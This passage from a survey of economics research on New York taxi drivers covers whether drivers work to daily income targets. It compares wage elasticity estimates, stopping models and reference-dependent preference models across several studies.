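Cabs are still harder to find in the rain, because about 7 percent fewer are out. Farber infers that some drivers stop because driving in the rain is unpleasant and pays no better. He suggests a rain surcharge and calculates that, with an elasticity of 0.5, a surcharge of about 14 percent would bring the missing cabs back.

This refutes the story about rain, but it doesn't test whether drivers have targets, because a driver who wants to make $240 has no reason to go home early in weather that leaves his earnings unchanged. The rain is more useful as an example of how a shared reason to stop can look like an income target. If it had also raised earnings a little, a researcher who ignored the weather would have found high wages and fewer cabs, and might have concluded that drivers had targets when they only disliked getting stuck in wet traffic.

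### Counting breaks as work

Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, show that small samples and bad handwriting don't fully explain the negative slopes of 1997. They applied the 1997 method and Farber's to about 787,000 shifts from the electronic records for 2012. With the instruments and controls of the 1997 study they got an elasticity of −0.680, and with Farber's they got 0.516. Farber's richer controls may not be the whole explanation for the difference, since his own estimate without any controls was 0.23. The instruments also differ, as he used the average of other drivers' earnings instead of three percentiles.

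Buchholz and colleagues attribute the negative slope to drivers stopping more often to eat or rest as the day goes on. They found that a driver earns less per hour the longer he has been out, even compared with other drivers at the same time and in much the same part of the city. By the end of a typical eight- or nine-hour shift, his average for the day has fallen by around $2 an hour, mainly because more time passes between passengers. The distance he drives between fares hardly changes until the ninth hour and grows only slightly after that, whereas it would probably grow more if tired drivers were getting worse at finding passengers.

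The records count a lunch break as working time, which lowers the average hourly wage recorded for long shifts. Suppose a driver earns $32 for each hour he works, excluding breaks. On Monday he drives for six hours without a break and earns $192. On Tuesday he is out for nine hours, including a one-hour break, and earns $256. His recorded wage is $32 on Monday and $28.44 on Tuesday, so he appears to have worked longer on the day that paid less. Excluding the break, he worked six hours on Monday and eight on Tuesday, at the same wage.

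An instrument based on other drivers' earnings would remove most of the bias from breaks if long shifts fell on random dates, because one driver's breaks don't affect what the others earn. But drivers may have common reasons to work late on some dates. On those dates they all take more breaks, which lowers their average hourly earnings, so the instrument is low on days when everyone worked long hours. Buchholz and colleagues call the effect of breaks a technology bias, and argue that the instruments used so far cannot fully correct it.

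They then changed how they counted working time. They first subtracted any part of a wait between passengers beyond 30 minutes, then any part beyond 10 minutes. Finally, they replaced the actual waits with those expected for the hour, day, location and driver, and added these to the time spent on trips.

| Working time | 1997 method | Farber's method |
|---|---|---|
| The whole shift | −0.680 | 0.516 |
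| Without waits beyond 30 minutes | −0.365 | 0.970 |
| Without waits beyond 10 minutes | 0.047 | 1.507 |
| Trips plus expected waits | 0.416 | 1.872 |

The elasticity from the 1997 method changes from clearly negative to clearly positive even though the drivers, shifts and instruments stay the same. It is still negative with the 30-minute cutoff, which is consistent with Camerer and colleagues' report that removing such breaks left their results much the same.

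However, subtracting long waits can also remove working time, because drivers wait longer for passengers when business is bad. A driver who never takes a break might be out for 9 hours on a slow day, including 1.5 hours of waiting beyond the ten-minute mark, and 8.5 hours on a busy day, including half an hour of such waiting. He worked less on the busy day, but after the subtraction he seems to have worked 7.5 hours on the slow day and 8 on the busy one, which reverses the sign of the slope. Using expected waits has a similar effect, since it replaces the long searches of a slow day with average ones.

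This may be why the estimates in the last column are so high. An elasticity of 1.872 would mean that a driver who earned 10 percent more per hour one day would work almost 20 percent longer. Buchholz and colleagues' dynamic model implies an elasticity of only about 0.7. They find that breaks don't vary systematically with what a driver has earned so far that day, which supports their view that breaks result from the length of the shift. But the records don't show whether a driver is eating lunch or looking for a passenger, so any cutoff will count some rest as work or some work as rest. The true figure for the 1997 method is probably above −0.680, but we can't determine from the table how far above.

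### From the slope to the driver's values

We could measure a negative slope accurately and still not know what drivers want, because the loss-averse driver, the rule-follower and the committed driver would all go home early on a moderately good day they didn't expect.

A positive slope is better evidence, because it counts against the idea that most drivers stop at a fixed sum on most days. Some drivers could still do so occasionally. A driver who works to an income target on four shifts in ten, and has an elasticity of 1 on the other six, will show an elasticity of about 0.2 if wages vary equally on both kinds of shift. That is higher than the average for Farber's day drivers. A positive slope is also consistent with drivers having targets for hours as well as income, or kinks too small to matter on most days.

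Working longer on high-wage days also doesn't prove that a driver is doing what he would want on reflection. He may follow a rule of never wasting a busy evening, even when he would rather be at home with his children. His hours would then match the neoclassical prediction, and an observer who assumed he was optimizing would underestimate how much he values those evenings at home.

Even if the neoclassical model is correct, an observer needs an accurate wage elasticity to infer a driver's values. In Farber's utility function, a neoclassical driver's elasticity is 1/ν, where ν sets how fast his dislike of work grows during the day. An elasticity of 0.516 makes ν about 1.9, so driving is nearly four times as unpleasant after eight hours as after four. An elasticity of 1.872 makes ν about 0.53, so driving is only 1.4 times as unpleasant. The calculations behind the two elasticities differ only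 in whether they use the actual or expected waits between passengers.

The same calculation with −0.680 gives a negative ν, which would mean that the driver finds his work less tiring as the day goes on and never has a reason to go home. An observer who got this result would know that something was wrong with the model or the data. But 1.9 and 0.53 are both believable, so an observer who had counted the hours wrongly would get no such warning.

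## Modeling the decision to stop after each trip

A taxi driver can't choose his hours at a known wage, because he learns the day's wage only as he drives. Farber (2005), in *Is tomorrow another day?*, criticized how Camerer and colleagues defined and measured a daily wage, and instead modeled the decision to stop or continue after each trip.

Using one average wage for a whole shift can mislead a researcher even when the records are accurate. Suppose a driver means to work eight hours whatever he earns, but sometimes runs over. If the last hours of the night pay best, his longer shifts will have a higher average wage, and he will seem to work longer because the pay is better. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Online Appendix to Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, give an example like this and find signs of the problem in New York. Between 10 p.m. and 1:30 a.m., when about half of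 the night drivers go home, average earnings rise on weekends and fall on weekdays. For the same group of drivers, the estimated wage elasticity of night shifts was 1.28 on weekends and 0.28 on weekdays.

### The stopping equation

The simplest version of the stopping model is

Pr(stop) = a × h + b × y + c × X + m

h is the number of hours the driver has worked so far, and y is the money he has taken in. X is anything else that might affect his decision, such as the time, the place and the weather, and m is his own general tendency to stop. The coefficient b measures how his likelihood of stopping differs between evenings when he has worked equally long in similar conditions but earned different amounts.

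Suppose the drivers from the earlier $240 example have worked eight hours. Another fare would pay $11 and take 20 minutes, and the neoclassical driver would need about $10.20 to make up for the extra effort. He accepts the fare whether he has made $220 or $260, because he keeps that money even if he stops. The loss-averse driver values the $11 at $13.20 if he has made $220 and at $8.80 if he has made $260, so he keeps driving in the first case and goes home in the second.

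For the neoclassical driver, a is positive because he gets tired, and b is practically zero. For the loss-averse driver and the committed driver, both are positive. A rule-follower who looks only at his takings has a positive b, but his a is zero because his hours don't help predict when he stops once we know his income. A driver with a target only for hours has a positive a and a b of zero, like the neoclassical driver. A positive b therefore suggests that a driver is keeping track of his income, but it doesn't show whether he does so because of loss aversion, a commitment, or a simple rule.

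Strictly speaking, the neoclassical driver's b is slightly above zero, since each dollar makes him a little richer and so a little less eager to work. Thakral and Tô calculated that this could explain the income effect they found only if an extra $150 on top of a yearly income of $25,000 halved the value of the next dollar, which is not believable.

The stopping model doesn't divide income by hours, so it avoids the division bias of the earlier regressions. But misread times can still bias b. When the recorded hours are wrong, a driver's income gives extra information about how long he has really worked, so b picks up some of the effect of tiredness.

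### Twenty-one drivers

Farber collected 584 trip sheets from 21 drivers, covering 13,461 trips between June 2000 and May 2001. All the drivers leased their cabs by the week, and Crawford and Meng think the drivers were unlikely to sublet them, so most of the drivers probably had no partner waiting to take over the cab at five o'clock.

Before Farber controlled for differences between drivers, he found that those who had earned more so far in a shift were significantly more likely to stop. Once he added driver effects and other controls, income no longer had a significant effect, but hours still did. Crawford and Meng found the same when they fitted the model to 8,958 of the trips. Without controls, an extra $100 raised the probability of stopping by 3.5 percentage points. With controls, the increase was 2.0 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*,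 the working paper that preceded the article, Farber (2003) called income "weakly related, at best" to stopping and concluded that the drivers were not working to targets.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the estimate is imprecise. In Farber's estimate with all the controls, an extra $100 after 8.5 hours raised the probability of stopping by 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5. Thakral and Tô converted this into an elasticity of stopping, the percentage change in the probability of stopping for a 1 percent increase in income. They got 0.121, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.44. So a driver with 10 percent more income might be anywhere from 2 percent less likely to 4 percent more likely to stop.

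Suppose an observer considers it equally likely that the true elasticity is 0 or 0.3. An estimate of 0.121 is only about 1.4 times as probable if the elasticity is 0 as it is if the elasticity is 0.3, so it should raise the observer's confidence in 0 from 50 to 58 percent. Farber could not reject the neoclassical model, but a study with this much uncertainty would fail to find a significant effect more than half the time even if the true elasticity were 0.3, which would mean that drivers cared moderately about the day's income.

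Combining all the shifts may also have hidden differences between them. Crawford and Meng split the shifts by whether the driver earned more or less in the first hour than he could expect. After a good first hour, hours worked had a significant effect on stopping and income didn't, while after a poor one the reverse was true. They argue that a neoclassical model can't explain this reversal, since the quality of the first hour should hardly matter by mid-afternoon. But an extra $100 in income had almost the same estimated effect on the probability of stopping in both groups, at 3.5 and 3.7 percentage points, though only the second was significant. The effect of another hour's work differed much more, at 2.8 and 0.5 points. The reversal is therefore better evidence that the effect of hours changes than that the effect of income does.

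### When hours look like income

Hours and income rise together during a shift, so a researcher who models the effect of hours incorrectly can mistake part of it for an effect of income.

Imagine a driver who pays no attention to his income. The probability that he stops is 2 percent after three hours, 5 percent after six and 20 percent after nine, and by those times he usually has $100, $190 and $270. A researcher who uses straight lines can fit all three probabilities exactly with

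Pr(stop) = 0.11 + 0.37h − 0.012y

According to this equation, an extra $10 makes the driver 12 percentage points less likely to go home. Now suppose he behaves in the same way but usually has $290 after nine hours. The equation that fits becomes

Pr(stop) = −0.13 − 0.35h + 0.012y

and an extra $10 seems to make him 12 points more likely to go home. Both equations are wrong about income because his tiredness builds up slowly and then quickly, which a straight line can't represent. In real records, income also varies between shifts of the same length, which makes the error smaller but doesn't necessarily remove it.

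Farber also tried a version that sorts hours and income into bands, so that the effect of hours need not be linear. But this version treats every trip that ends between eight and nine hours into the shift as equally late. At about $31 an hour, a driver near the end of that band will usually have earned some $25 more than one near the beginning. He will also be more tired, and some of the effect of his tiredness will show up as an effect of the extra income.

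Thakral and Tô's solution is to fit a separate equation at each point in the shift:

Pr(stop) = f(h) + b(h) × y + c(h) × X + m(h)

The estimate of the effect of income at 8.5 hours uses only trips that end within ten minutes of that point. Every coefficient can change over the shift, including m, the driver's tendency to stop. The model can therefore represent one driver who always stops by the seventh hour and another who rarely stops before the tenth. In the simpler versions, m raises or lowers the probability of stopping by the same amount all day.

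They tested the methods on simulated drivers whose decisions did not depend on income, using a sample of more than 3 million trips by 1,000 drivers. In one simulation, every driver has a 5 percent chance of stopping after each trip and always stops once he has worked more than 9.5 hours. In the other, each driver has his own limit, an hour below his actual average. The table shows how much a 20 percent higher income appears to change the probability of stopping after 8.5 hours, when the true effect is always zero.

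| Method | Same limit for everyone | A different limit for each driver |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | −0.009 | −0.026 |
| Bands, as in Farber's later work | 0.038 | −0.010 |
| Separate equation every ten minutes | −0.003 | −0.002 |

In the first simulation, a researcher would conclude that a high income keeps drivers at work if they used straight lines, and that it sends drivers home if they used bands. With both methods, statistical tests wrongly found an income effect in both simulations. The separate equations estimated effects indistinguishable from zero, and over 1,000 repetitions they falsely found an effect about as often as expected by chance.

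### What the controls remove

Thakral and Tô then applied their method to the 2013 records. About 2.3 million trips ended within ten minutes of 8.5 hours into a shift, close to the median shift length. When they controlled only for time spent working, the elasticity of stopping with respect to income was −0.004, so income seemed to have no effect.

This first estimate compares different drivers. If drivers who earn more also tend to work longer shifts, a high income will look like a reason to keep working. When Thakral and Tô controlled for each driver's tendency to stop, the elasticity rose to 0.44.

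The next problem is that drivers tend to work longer when they expect a day to pay well. On a busy Friday night, a driver may have already earned plenty and still have good reason to continue. Adding controls for the date and for each hour of the week accounted for the difference between good and bad times to work, and raised the elasticity again, to 0.83.

It then fell to 0.31 when they controlled for which of 195 areas of the city the trip ended in. A long ride to Queens brings a large fare, but it may also leave the driver near his home or the garage, where it is convenient to stop. The drop-off location also affects how much he can expect to earn next. Without this control, a driver who quits because he is close to home can be mistaken for one who quits because he has made enough money. Adding controls for rain, temperature and wind barely changed the estimate, which ended at 0.30 with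 a confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.34.

The effect of income on stopping is small but clearly above zero. Earning 10 percent more, or about $26, raises a driver's probability of stopping from 13.2 percent to about 13.6 percent. Working ten more minutes raises it by more than 7 percent of its starting level, so the extra $26 has about the same effect as four more minutes of work. With an effect this small, few of these drivers can be following a rigid rule to go home once they earn a fixed sum.

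The choice of equation matters even with the full set of controls and millions of trips. This table shows the elasticity of stopping at 8.5 hours, separately for day and night shifts.

| Method | Day shifts | Night shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | −0.12 | 0.30 |
| Separate bands for hours and income | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Bands for each combination of hours and income | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Separate equation at 8.5 hours | 0.27 | 0.27 |

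A researcher would conclude that income matters to night drivers when using straight lines, but to day drivers when using bands. Farber used bands when he applied the stopping model to the 2009–2013 records, and again found that income was at best weakly related to stopping. Thakral and Tô calculate from his figures an elasticity of 0.91 for day shifts and 0.07 for night shifts. With their own method, they find nearly the same effect in both groups.

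They estimated an elasticity of 0.32 for experienced drivers and only 0.05 for drivers who had started that spring or later. If drivers learned to ignore their income, we would expect the opposite. However, the estimates don't show a clear change as individual new drivers gained experience. The elasticity was 0.63 among 261 drivers who apparently owned their cabs and did not share them. A license to operate a cab independently cost about $967,000 on average in 2013, so these drivers probably didn't stop when they had enough cash for the day's bills.

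### Tired workers in Chennai

Even a flexible equation can't control for something nobody recorded, such as a worker's energy. Bessone and Pugliese argued that differences in energy can look like income targeting. They tested this with data from a trial in Chennai, India, in which 452 people did data entry for up to 28 days and could largely choose their hours. Pay per piece of work switched at random between a high and a low rate during the day.

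In a standard stopping model, the income effect was strong, larger than the estimates for taxi drivers. Pay was random, so whatever made people want to leave could not also have raised their pay. But workers decided whether to continue, so those who stayed after low pay could still have been more energetic than the rest.

Bessone and Pugliese therefore looked only at workers who had just been through a period of low pay. Anyone who kept working through it must have had enough energy to do so, and in their model, pay from earlier in the day gives no further information about that energy. If earlier pay still predicted who stopped, that would be evidence of a real income effect. It didn't, and they had enough data to detect an effect, so their null result is stronger evidence than Farber's in 2005.

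Their method requires a worker's energy to be fairly stable through the day. It also can't measure the effect of pay from the period just before the decision, and Thakral and Tô find that recent earnings affect taxi drivers most. The Chennai result shows that an estimate like the 0.30 from New York can arise without income targets, but because of these limits it doesn't prove that the New York estimate comes from tired drivers.

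### Why better predictions do not settle the question

Income makes little difference to predictions of when drivers stop, so it is hard to choose between these models by comparing how well they predict. Out of 1,000 trips that end 8.5 hours into a shift, about 132 will be the last of the shift. Thakral and Tô's estimate implies that this number would rise to about 136 if every driver had earned $26 more. A model that ignored income would still predict 132, an error of about four trips in 1,000.

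With millions of trips, a researcher could detect even this small improvement. It would show that income helps predict stopping, but income would do so even if it were only a sign of tiredness.

It is even harder to decide whether to control for the location of the last trip. Including it improves the predictions if drivers stop because they happen to be near home, but also if a driver who has reached his target starts looking for a passenger who is going his way. In the second case, the location is part of how he acts on his target, so controlling for it removes some of the effect that the researcher is trying to measure. To estimate how much the day's income matters to the driver, the researcher has to decide which explanation is right, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.83 depending on the answer.

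## Specifying the target the driver compares earnings with

If a driver is more likely to go home when he has earned more, he may be comparing his earnings with a target. The stopping model doesn't identify that target, and loss aversion makes no predictions until one is specified. If a driver goes home with $200, he stopped as soon as he reached his target if it was $200, kept driving long after he reached it if it was $150, and stopped short of it if it was $260. As with the rule-follower, any record can be explained if the target is allowed to change freely.

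Economists have therefore tried several ways of specifying the target. They have estimated it from drivers' decisions to stop work, set it equal to what the driver expects to earn, calculated it from his earlier shifts, and allowed it to change during a shift. The choice affects how loss-averse the driver appears to be, and even whether he seems to work less on good days.

### A hidden target

*Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (Farber, 2008) assumes that the driver knows his target but the researcher doesn't. Farber returned to his trip sheets from 2000 and 2001. In his model, each driver has his own average target, and the target for a given day is that average plus a random amount, with the same spread for every driver. The driver's probability of stopping can jump once his income passes the day's target. Because Farber can't observe the target, he calculates how probable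 the driver's decisions would be under each possible target and averages the results. He then finds the average target for each driver, the spread and the size of the jump that together make all the recorded decisions most probable.

As Crawford and Meng recount, a sufficiently detailed version of this model fitted the data better than a neoclassical one, and drivers became substantially more likely to stop when they reached their estimated targets. But the targets varied widely from day to day, the estimate of that variation was imprecise, and most shifts ended before the driver reached his target. Farber concluded that these results were inconsistent with reference dependence playing an important role.

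Suppose a driver's targets average $200, and passing the day's target makes him 10 percentage points more likely to stop after a trip. If his targets have a standard deviation of $5, his probability of stopping rises by 9.5 points as his income goes from $190 to $210, and we can predict fairly well when he will go home. If the standard deviation is $50, the same $20 increase raises it by only 1.6 points. He cares about his target just as much as before, but we can no longer use it to predict when he will go home.

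Crawford and Meng argue that Farber's assumptions created some of this instability. He assumed a driver's average target was the same every day of the week, but the drivers earned systematically more from Thursday to Sunday. Suppose a driver always aims for $180 on Mondays and $240 on Fridays. His targets are stable, but a model with a single average of $210 treats the $30 differences from that average as random.

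It is also odd that most shifts ended below the target. A driver who aims for what he normally earns should reach his target on roughly half his shifts. Farber's hidden targets therefore can't be accurate forecasts of the day's income, although they could be what drivers hope to earn.

### The target as an expectation

Farber had already argued in a 2004 working paper of the same title that day-to-day variation in the target "seriously limits the predictive power" of the model. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, replied that a target can vary without being arbitrary, and equated it with what the driver expects to earn. If he generally makes $200 a day, his target is probably close to $200. It is higher on a holiday that he knows will be busy, and presumably zero on a day off.

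The relevant expectation is one the driver held in the recent past. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of someone who has long expected to receive $100 and learns five minutes beforehand that it won't arrive. She changes her beliefs at once but still feels the missing $100 as a loss. If reference points changed as fast as beliefs, people wouldn't feel surprises as gains or losses.

What a driver expects to earn depends on how long he plans to work, which in turn depends on what he expects to earn. Suppose the driver with the $240 target knows that he will earn exactly $30 an hour, and has targets for both hours and income, with losses weighing one and a half times as much as gains. If he plans to work ten hours, he will, because going home earlier would mean losing income he had counted on. If he plans to work six, he will stop at six, because staying longer would mean losing free time. He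 would carry out any plan between 5.3 and 12 hours.

Kőszegi and Rabin call such a self-consistent plan a personal equilibrium, and assume that people choose the best one available. When nothing is uncertain, a driver who carries out his plan gets what he expected, so he feels no gain or loss whichever plan he chose. The plans then differ only in consumption utility, and the best one is to work eight hours, as the neoclassical driver does. He also responds to an expected raise as a neoclassical driver would, for the same reason.

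Surprises have a different effect. Kőszegi and Rabin divide the day into a morning and an afternoon, and ask how much the afternoon must pay for a driver to stay. Suppose an afternoon's driving costs him the equivalent of $100 in effort, gain-loss utility counts as much as consumption utility, and losses weigh twice as much as gains. He expects a bad afternoon, when he would certainly go home, with probability p, and otherwise an afternoon so good that he would certainly work. Today's afternoon turns out to be in between. If he ended the morning S dollars short of what he expected, their formula for the lowest pay he will accept becomes

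[(2 + p) × 100 − p × S] / (3 − p)

If p is one half and the morning went as expected, he will work in the afternoon for $100 or more, whether he expected and made $120 or $170. But if he expected $120 and made only $70, he will work for $90 or more, because part of the afternoon's income makes up for a loss. If he thought good afternoons more likely, so that p is a quarter, he will work for $82 or more after a morning that went as expected. He had counted on working and earning the extra income, so going home feels more like a loss and working feels less like one.

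So the model predicts that a driver will work longer when he expects higher pay and may quit earlier when high pay surprises him. Kőszegi and Rabin hoped to provide a "zero-degrees-of-freedom" way to add reference dependence to any economic model, but they admitted that a researcher still has to judge which recent expectations count. A driver who planned his Friday on Sunday may have a different target from one who first thought about it on Friday morning. The target may also depend on more than expectations. Dupas and Robinson (2013) found that the bicycle-taxi drivers' targets in Kenya depended partly on forecasts of their earnings and partly on how much cash they needed that day.

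### Averages of earlier shifts

Crawford and Meng applied this theory to Farber's trip sheets. They set a driver's income target for a Friday, for example, equal to his average income on earlier Fridays, and set his hours target the same way. This rule kept them from choosing whatever targets fit the data, and they left out the current shift so that its outcome wouldn't be used to explain itself. But the sample has only about 28 shifts per driver, or four for each day of the week, so a typical target is the average of about two earlier shifts. They also had to drop each driver's first shift on each day of the week, which had no earlier shifts to average. This left 10,337 of the 13,461 trips.

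A driver with targets for both income and hours becomes less willing to work each time he passes one. Suppose he would need $24 to work another hour if he ignored gains and losses relative to his targets, and that losses weigh one and a half times as much as gains. Before he reaches either target, he will work the hour for $16, because he is short of income and still has hours to spare. He needs $24 after passing one target and $36 after passing both. He reaches the income target first on a good day and the hours target first on a bad day.

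Crawford and Meng find that the target a driver reaches second usually has more influence. This would explain why, when they split the shifts by first-hour earnings, only hours had a significant effect after a good start and only income after a bad one. If drivers had mostly stopped at the first target they reached, the theory would have predicted the opposite pattern, which a 2008 version of the paper did report. They later decided that their original way of splitting the shifts had biased that result. Since the theory allows either pattern, finding one of them is only moderate evidence for it.

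Their other results test the targets more directly. With all the controls, a driver who had passed his hours target was 15.5 percentage points more likely to stop after a trip, and one who had passed his income target was 5.6 points more likely. Earning an extra $100 had no significant effect on whether he stopped, apart from taking him past his income target.

They also estimated the weight of a loss relative to a gain. A weight of 1 would mean that the driver is neoclassical. The estimates use the same trips but different targets. The last column gives the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model fits better.

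| Target | Weight on lost income | Weight on extra hours | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and hours, separate for each weekday | 1.51 | 2.31 | −1,321 |
| Income and hours, same for every weekday | 1.11 | 1.19 | −1,367 |
| Income only, separate for each weekday | 3.01 | none | −1,333 |

Ignoring the day of the week makes the drivers look almost neoclassical, and ignoring their hours targets doubles the apparent weight of lost income. The choice of targets can also reverse the predicted relationship between wages and hours. Crawford and Meng calculated how long a driver with targets of $160 and 7.8 hours would work at different wages. With the estimates that use separate targets for each day of the week, he works 9.6 hours at $16.70 an hour, 8.25 hours at $19.40, and 7.8 hours at wages from $21.30 to $25.30, and the correlation between his wage and his hours is −0.83. With the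 estimates that ignore the day of the week, he works only 3.5 hours at $16.70 and 7.8 hours at the higher wages, and the correlation is 0.80. The first set of estimates fits clearly better, which is a reason to prefer it, but a researcher who tried only the second would have concluded that the driver works longer when his wage is higher.

Crawford and Meng use the weekday version to reconcile the earlier findings. On bad days drivers stop when they reach their income target, so a higher wage shortens their shifts. On good days they stop when they reach their hours target, so the wage has little effect. The average elasticity of hours with respect to the wage is therefore negative, as Camerer and colleagues found. An expected raise also moves the targets, so it can still make drivers work longer. Drivers reach their targets at different points on different days, so in the combined data the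 probability of stopping rises smoothly with income and depends more clearly on hours, as Farber found in 2005.

### A target that moves during the shift

If a driver fixes his target in the morning, $20 earned at breakfast should affect his decision to go home as much as $20 earned in the last hour. Thakral and Tô tested this by separating each driver's income by the hour he earned it. Using the full set of controls, they estimated how much earning an extra 1 percent of the day's income in a particular hour changes the probability of stopping after 8.5 hours.

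| Hour in which the driver earned the extra money | Percentage change in the probability of stopping |
|---|---|
| First | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.04 |
| Third | −0.04 |
| Fourth | 0.10 |
| Fifth | 0.36 |
| Sixth | 0.49 |
| Seventh | 0.79 |
| Eighth | 1.02 |

Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.06, so the effects for the first four hours are not clearly different from zero. An extra $26 in the eighth hour raises the probability of stopping from 13.2 to about 14.6 percent, while the same $26 in the second hour barely changes it. The previous day's income has no significant effect. The pattern is similar for stopping decisions made earlier or later in the shift.

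The eighth-hour estimate was 1.65 before Thakral and Tô controlled for where the last trip ended, so location accounted for more than a third of it. The control barely changed the estimates for the other hours. Thakral and Tô also checked whether drivers were just tired from working hard for their recent fares, using the speeds of other cabs nearby to isolate earnings that came from lighter traffic. The results were less precise, but the most recent earnings still had a strong effect. Drivers' expectations about their next earnings could produce a similar pattern without any target.

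Thakral and Tô explain the pattern with a target that follows the driver's expectations, but slowly. After each trip, he forms a new expectation E of what he will earn that day, and his target becomes

new target = θ × old target + (1 − θ) × E

If θ is 1, the target stays where it was in the morning. If θ is 0, it changes as soon as the driver's expectations do, so surprises have no lasting effect and he behaves like a neoclassical driver. Thakral and Tô estimated θ at 0.84 per trip. At that rate, the target absorbs about 40 percent of a surprise within an hour and about 90 percent within four hours.

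### Following a $50 surprise

Suppose the loss-averse driver from the earlier examples earns $30 an hour and expects to make $240 in eight hours. One day a lucky fare brings him $50 more than usual. If his target rises by 40 percent of that surprise in the first hour, to $260, he is $30 closer to it than he would be on an ordinary day. After four hours the target is about $285, and he is only about $5 closer.

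The table shows when he goes home if the lucky fare comes after one hour of work or after six. The driver with an hours target weighs losses of either kind one and a half times as much as gains.

| How the target behaves | Surprise after one hour | Surprise after six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Income target stays at $240 | 6.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Income and hours targets stay at $240 and 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
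| Income target adjusts at once | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Income target adjusts by 40 percent an hour | Almost 8 hours | 7 hours |

With a fixed target, the driver passes $240 after six hours and twenty minutes and soon goes home, regardless of when the lucky fare came. With a slowly moving target, the timing matters. By the end of the day the target has almost fully adjusted to an early lucky fare, but after a late one he goes home an hour early.

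If the driver works eight hours despite an early surprise, an observer who assumes a fixed income target will conclude that he isn't loss-averse. But if the observer allows the target to move, the same evening is consistent with strong loss aversion. Under either assumption, the observer can't tell from these evenings whether the driver has an hours target. Thakral and Tô acknowledge that such a target is especially hard to distinguish from neoclassical behavior, since a driver may have made commitments for the time when he expects to finish.

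A moving target could also explain why Farber's hidden targets were unstable. The driver whose target moves slowly goes home with $240 on an ordinary day, about $289 after an early surprise and $260 after a late one. A researcher who assumes that each day has one fixed target will infer three different targets, although the driver follows the same rule every day.

In the large electronic file too, the estimate of how much drivers mind falling short depends on how the target is defined. When Thakral and Tô used each driver's average over all his shifts, they found that lost income weighs 1.48 times as much as gained income. The figure was 2.03 with his average for that weekday, 2.15 with his expectation at the end of the previous trip, and 2.62 with the slowly moving target. The slowly moving target fits best in this comparison. If the target caught up after every trip, the effect would drop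 sharply between the latest fare and all earlier ones, but it actually fades gradually.

In *Estimation of a Latent Reference Point*, Petterson (2024) again treated the target as hidden, using the 2013 records. He estimated a separate model for each driver with at least 6,000 trips, and let the target depend on expected income plus a hidden component that could change during the shift. Expected income explained much, but not all, of the target's movement. Some drivers showed a clear kink in how they valued income, while others showed almost none.

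Petterson simulated shifts using the estimates for one randomly chosen driver. An unexpected $25 after eight hours immediately raised the driver's target by about $31, and the target then settled about $20 higher than it would otherwise have been. A $25 shortfall at the same point hardly changed the target at first. If drivers generally adjust more to unexpected gains than to shortfalls, Thakral and Tô's single speed of adjustment is too simple. The immediate $31 increase is also hard to reconcile with their explanation, because when the target rises by more than the driver's income, he is further from it and has a reason to keep driving. However, Petterson's model measures income in steps of $25, so part of the increase may be due to rounding.

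### Testing the theory or rescuing it

A skeptic could say that economists keep changing the income target to save it from contrary evidence. When it seemed implausible that drivers would work less whenever pay rose, economists redefined the target as what a driver expects to earn. When income predicted stopping poorly, they added a target for hours. When money earned in the morning turned out not to affect whether drivers stopped in the afternoon, they let the target change during the shift. Crawford and Meng report Farber's complaint that a reference-dependent model has too many degrees of freedom for a fair comparison with a neoclassical one. Thakral and Tô themselves call the speed at which the target adjusts a degree of freedom.

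But each version excludes some behavior that researchers could have observed. If drivers regularly went home early on holidays they knew would pay well, that would contradict Kőszegi and Rabin's model. Crawford and Meng calculated drivers' targets from earlier shifts, so they could have found that passing a target made no difference to when drivers stopped. Thakral and Tô's formula always gives recent surprises at least as much weight as earlier ones, so no value of θ between 0 and 1 would have fitted if drivers had responded most to what they earned in the morning.

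The fixed morning target faced a harder test than the moving target, because Crawford and Meng had proposed it years earlier using other data. Thakral and Tô designed the moving target to explain why recent earnings matter most, then showed that it reproduces this pattern in the same records. They didn't fit the model directly to the hour-by-hour effects, so the close match is some evidence for it, but weaker evidence than a successful prediction made in advance would be. The fixed target partly failed its test. The 2013 drivers did seem to mind falling short of their weekday averages, but they didn't treat early and late earnings alike.

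The moving target improves predictions only slightly, as income does in the stopping model. The model with a moving target assigns a typical recorded decision a probability about 0.3 percent higher than a model without loss aversion does.

The speed of adjustment estimated in New York may not apply elsewhere either. Thakral and Tô cite a study of unemployed workers in Hungary by DellaVigna and colleagues, in which reference points took several months to adjust to a cut in benefits, compared with a few hours for the cabdrivers. The theory doesn't yet explain the difference, so a researcher applying it to another job has to estimate the speed again from the behavior of people in that job.

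## Modeling what the driver expects to earn next

A driver who quits after a lucrative trip may have reached his income target, or the trip may have left him somewhere without passengers. A neoclassical driver ignores what he has already earned and decides by the continuation value, which is what he can expect to gain by working longer, minus the effort. A long, well-paid trip out of Manhattan can raise his income while lowering his continuation value.

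### A good fare to the wrong place

The neoclassical driver from the earlier examples earns $30 an hour in Manhattan and goes home after eight hours. After six hours he has $180. Two more hours would bring in $60 and take effort equivalent to losing $52.50, so his continuation value is $7.50 and he keeps driving.

Now suppose his sixth hour ends with a trip to Queens that pays $20 more than usual. He has $200, but he would have to drive half an hour without a passenger to get back to Manhattan. If he then worked until his usual time, he would earn only $45 for the same $52.50 of effort, so he is better off going home. He works less on a day when he has earned more, even though he has no income target.

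The same trip earlier in the day has no such effect. If he is in Queens with x hours left until his usual finishing time, continuing to work is worth 1.875x² − 15 dollars, which is positive when more than about two hours and fifty minutes remain. So four hours into his shift he drives back to Manhattan and finishes at his usual time, but six hours in he goes home. A researcher would find that late windfalls make drivers quit and early ones don't, the pattern that Thakral and Tô explain with a slowly moving target.

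Whether he keeps working also depends on how far ahead he looks. If the trip to Queens ends after five hours, driving back and finishing the day is worth $1.88 to him, so he keeps working if he considers the rest of the shift. If he considers only the next fare, he goes home, because he would drive empty for 30 minutes and carry a passenger for 20, about $17 worth of effort, to earn $10.

### Hourly earnings outside Manhattan

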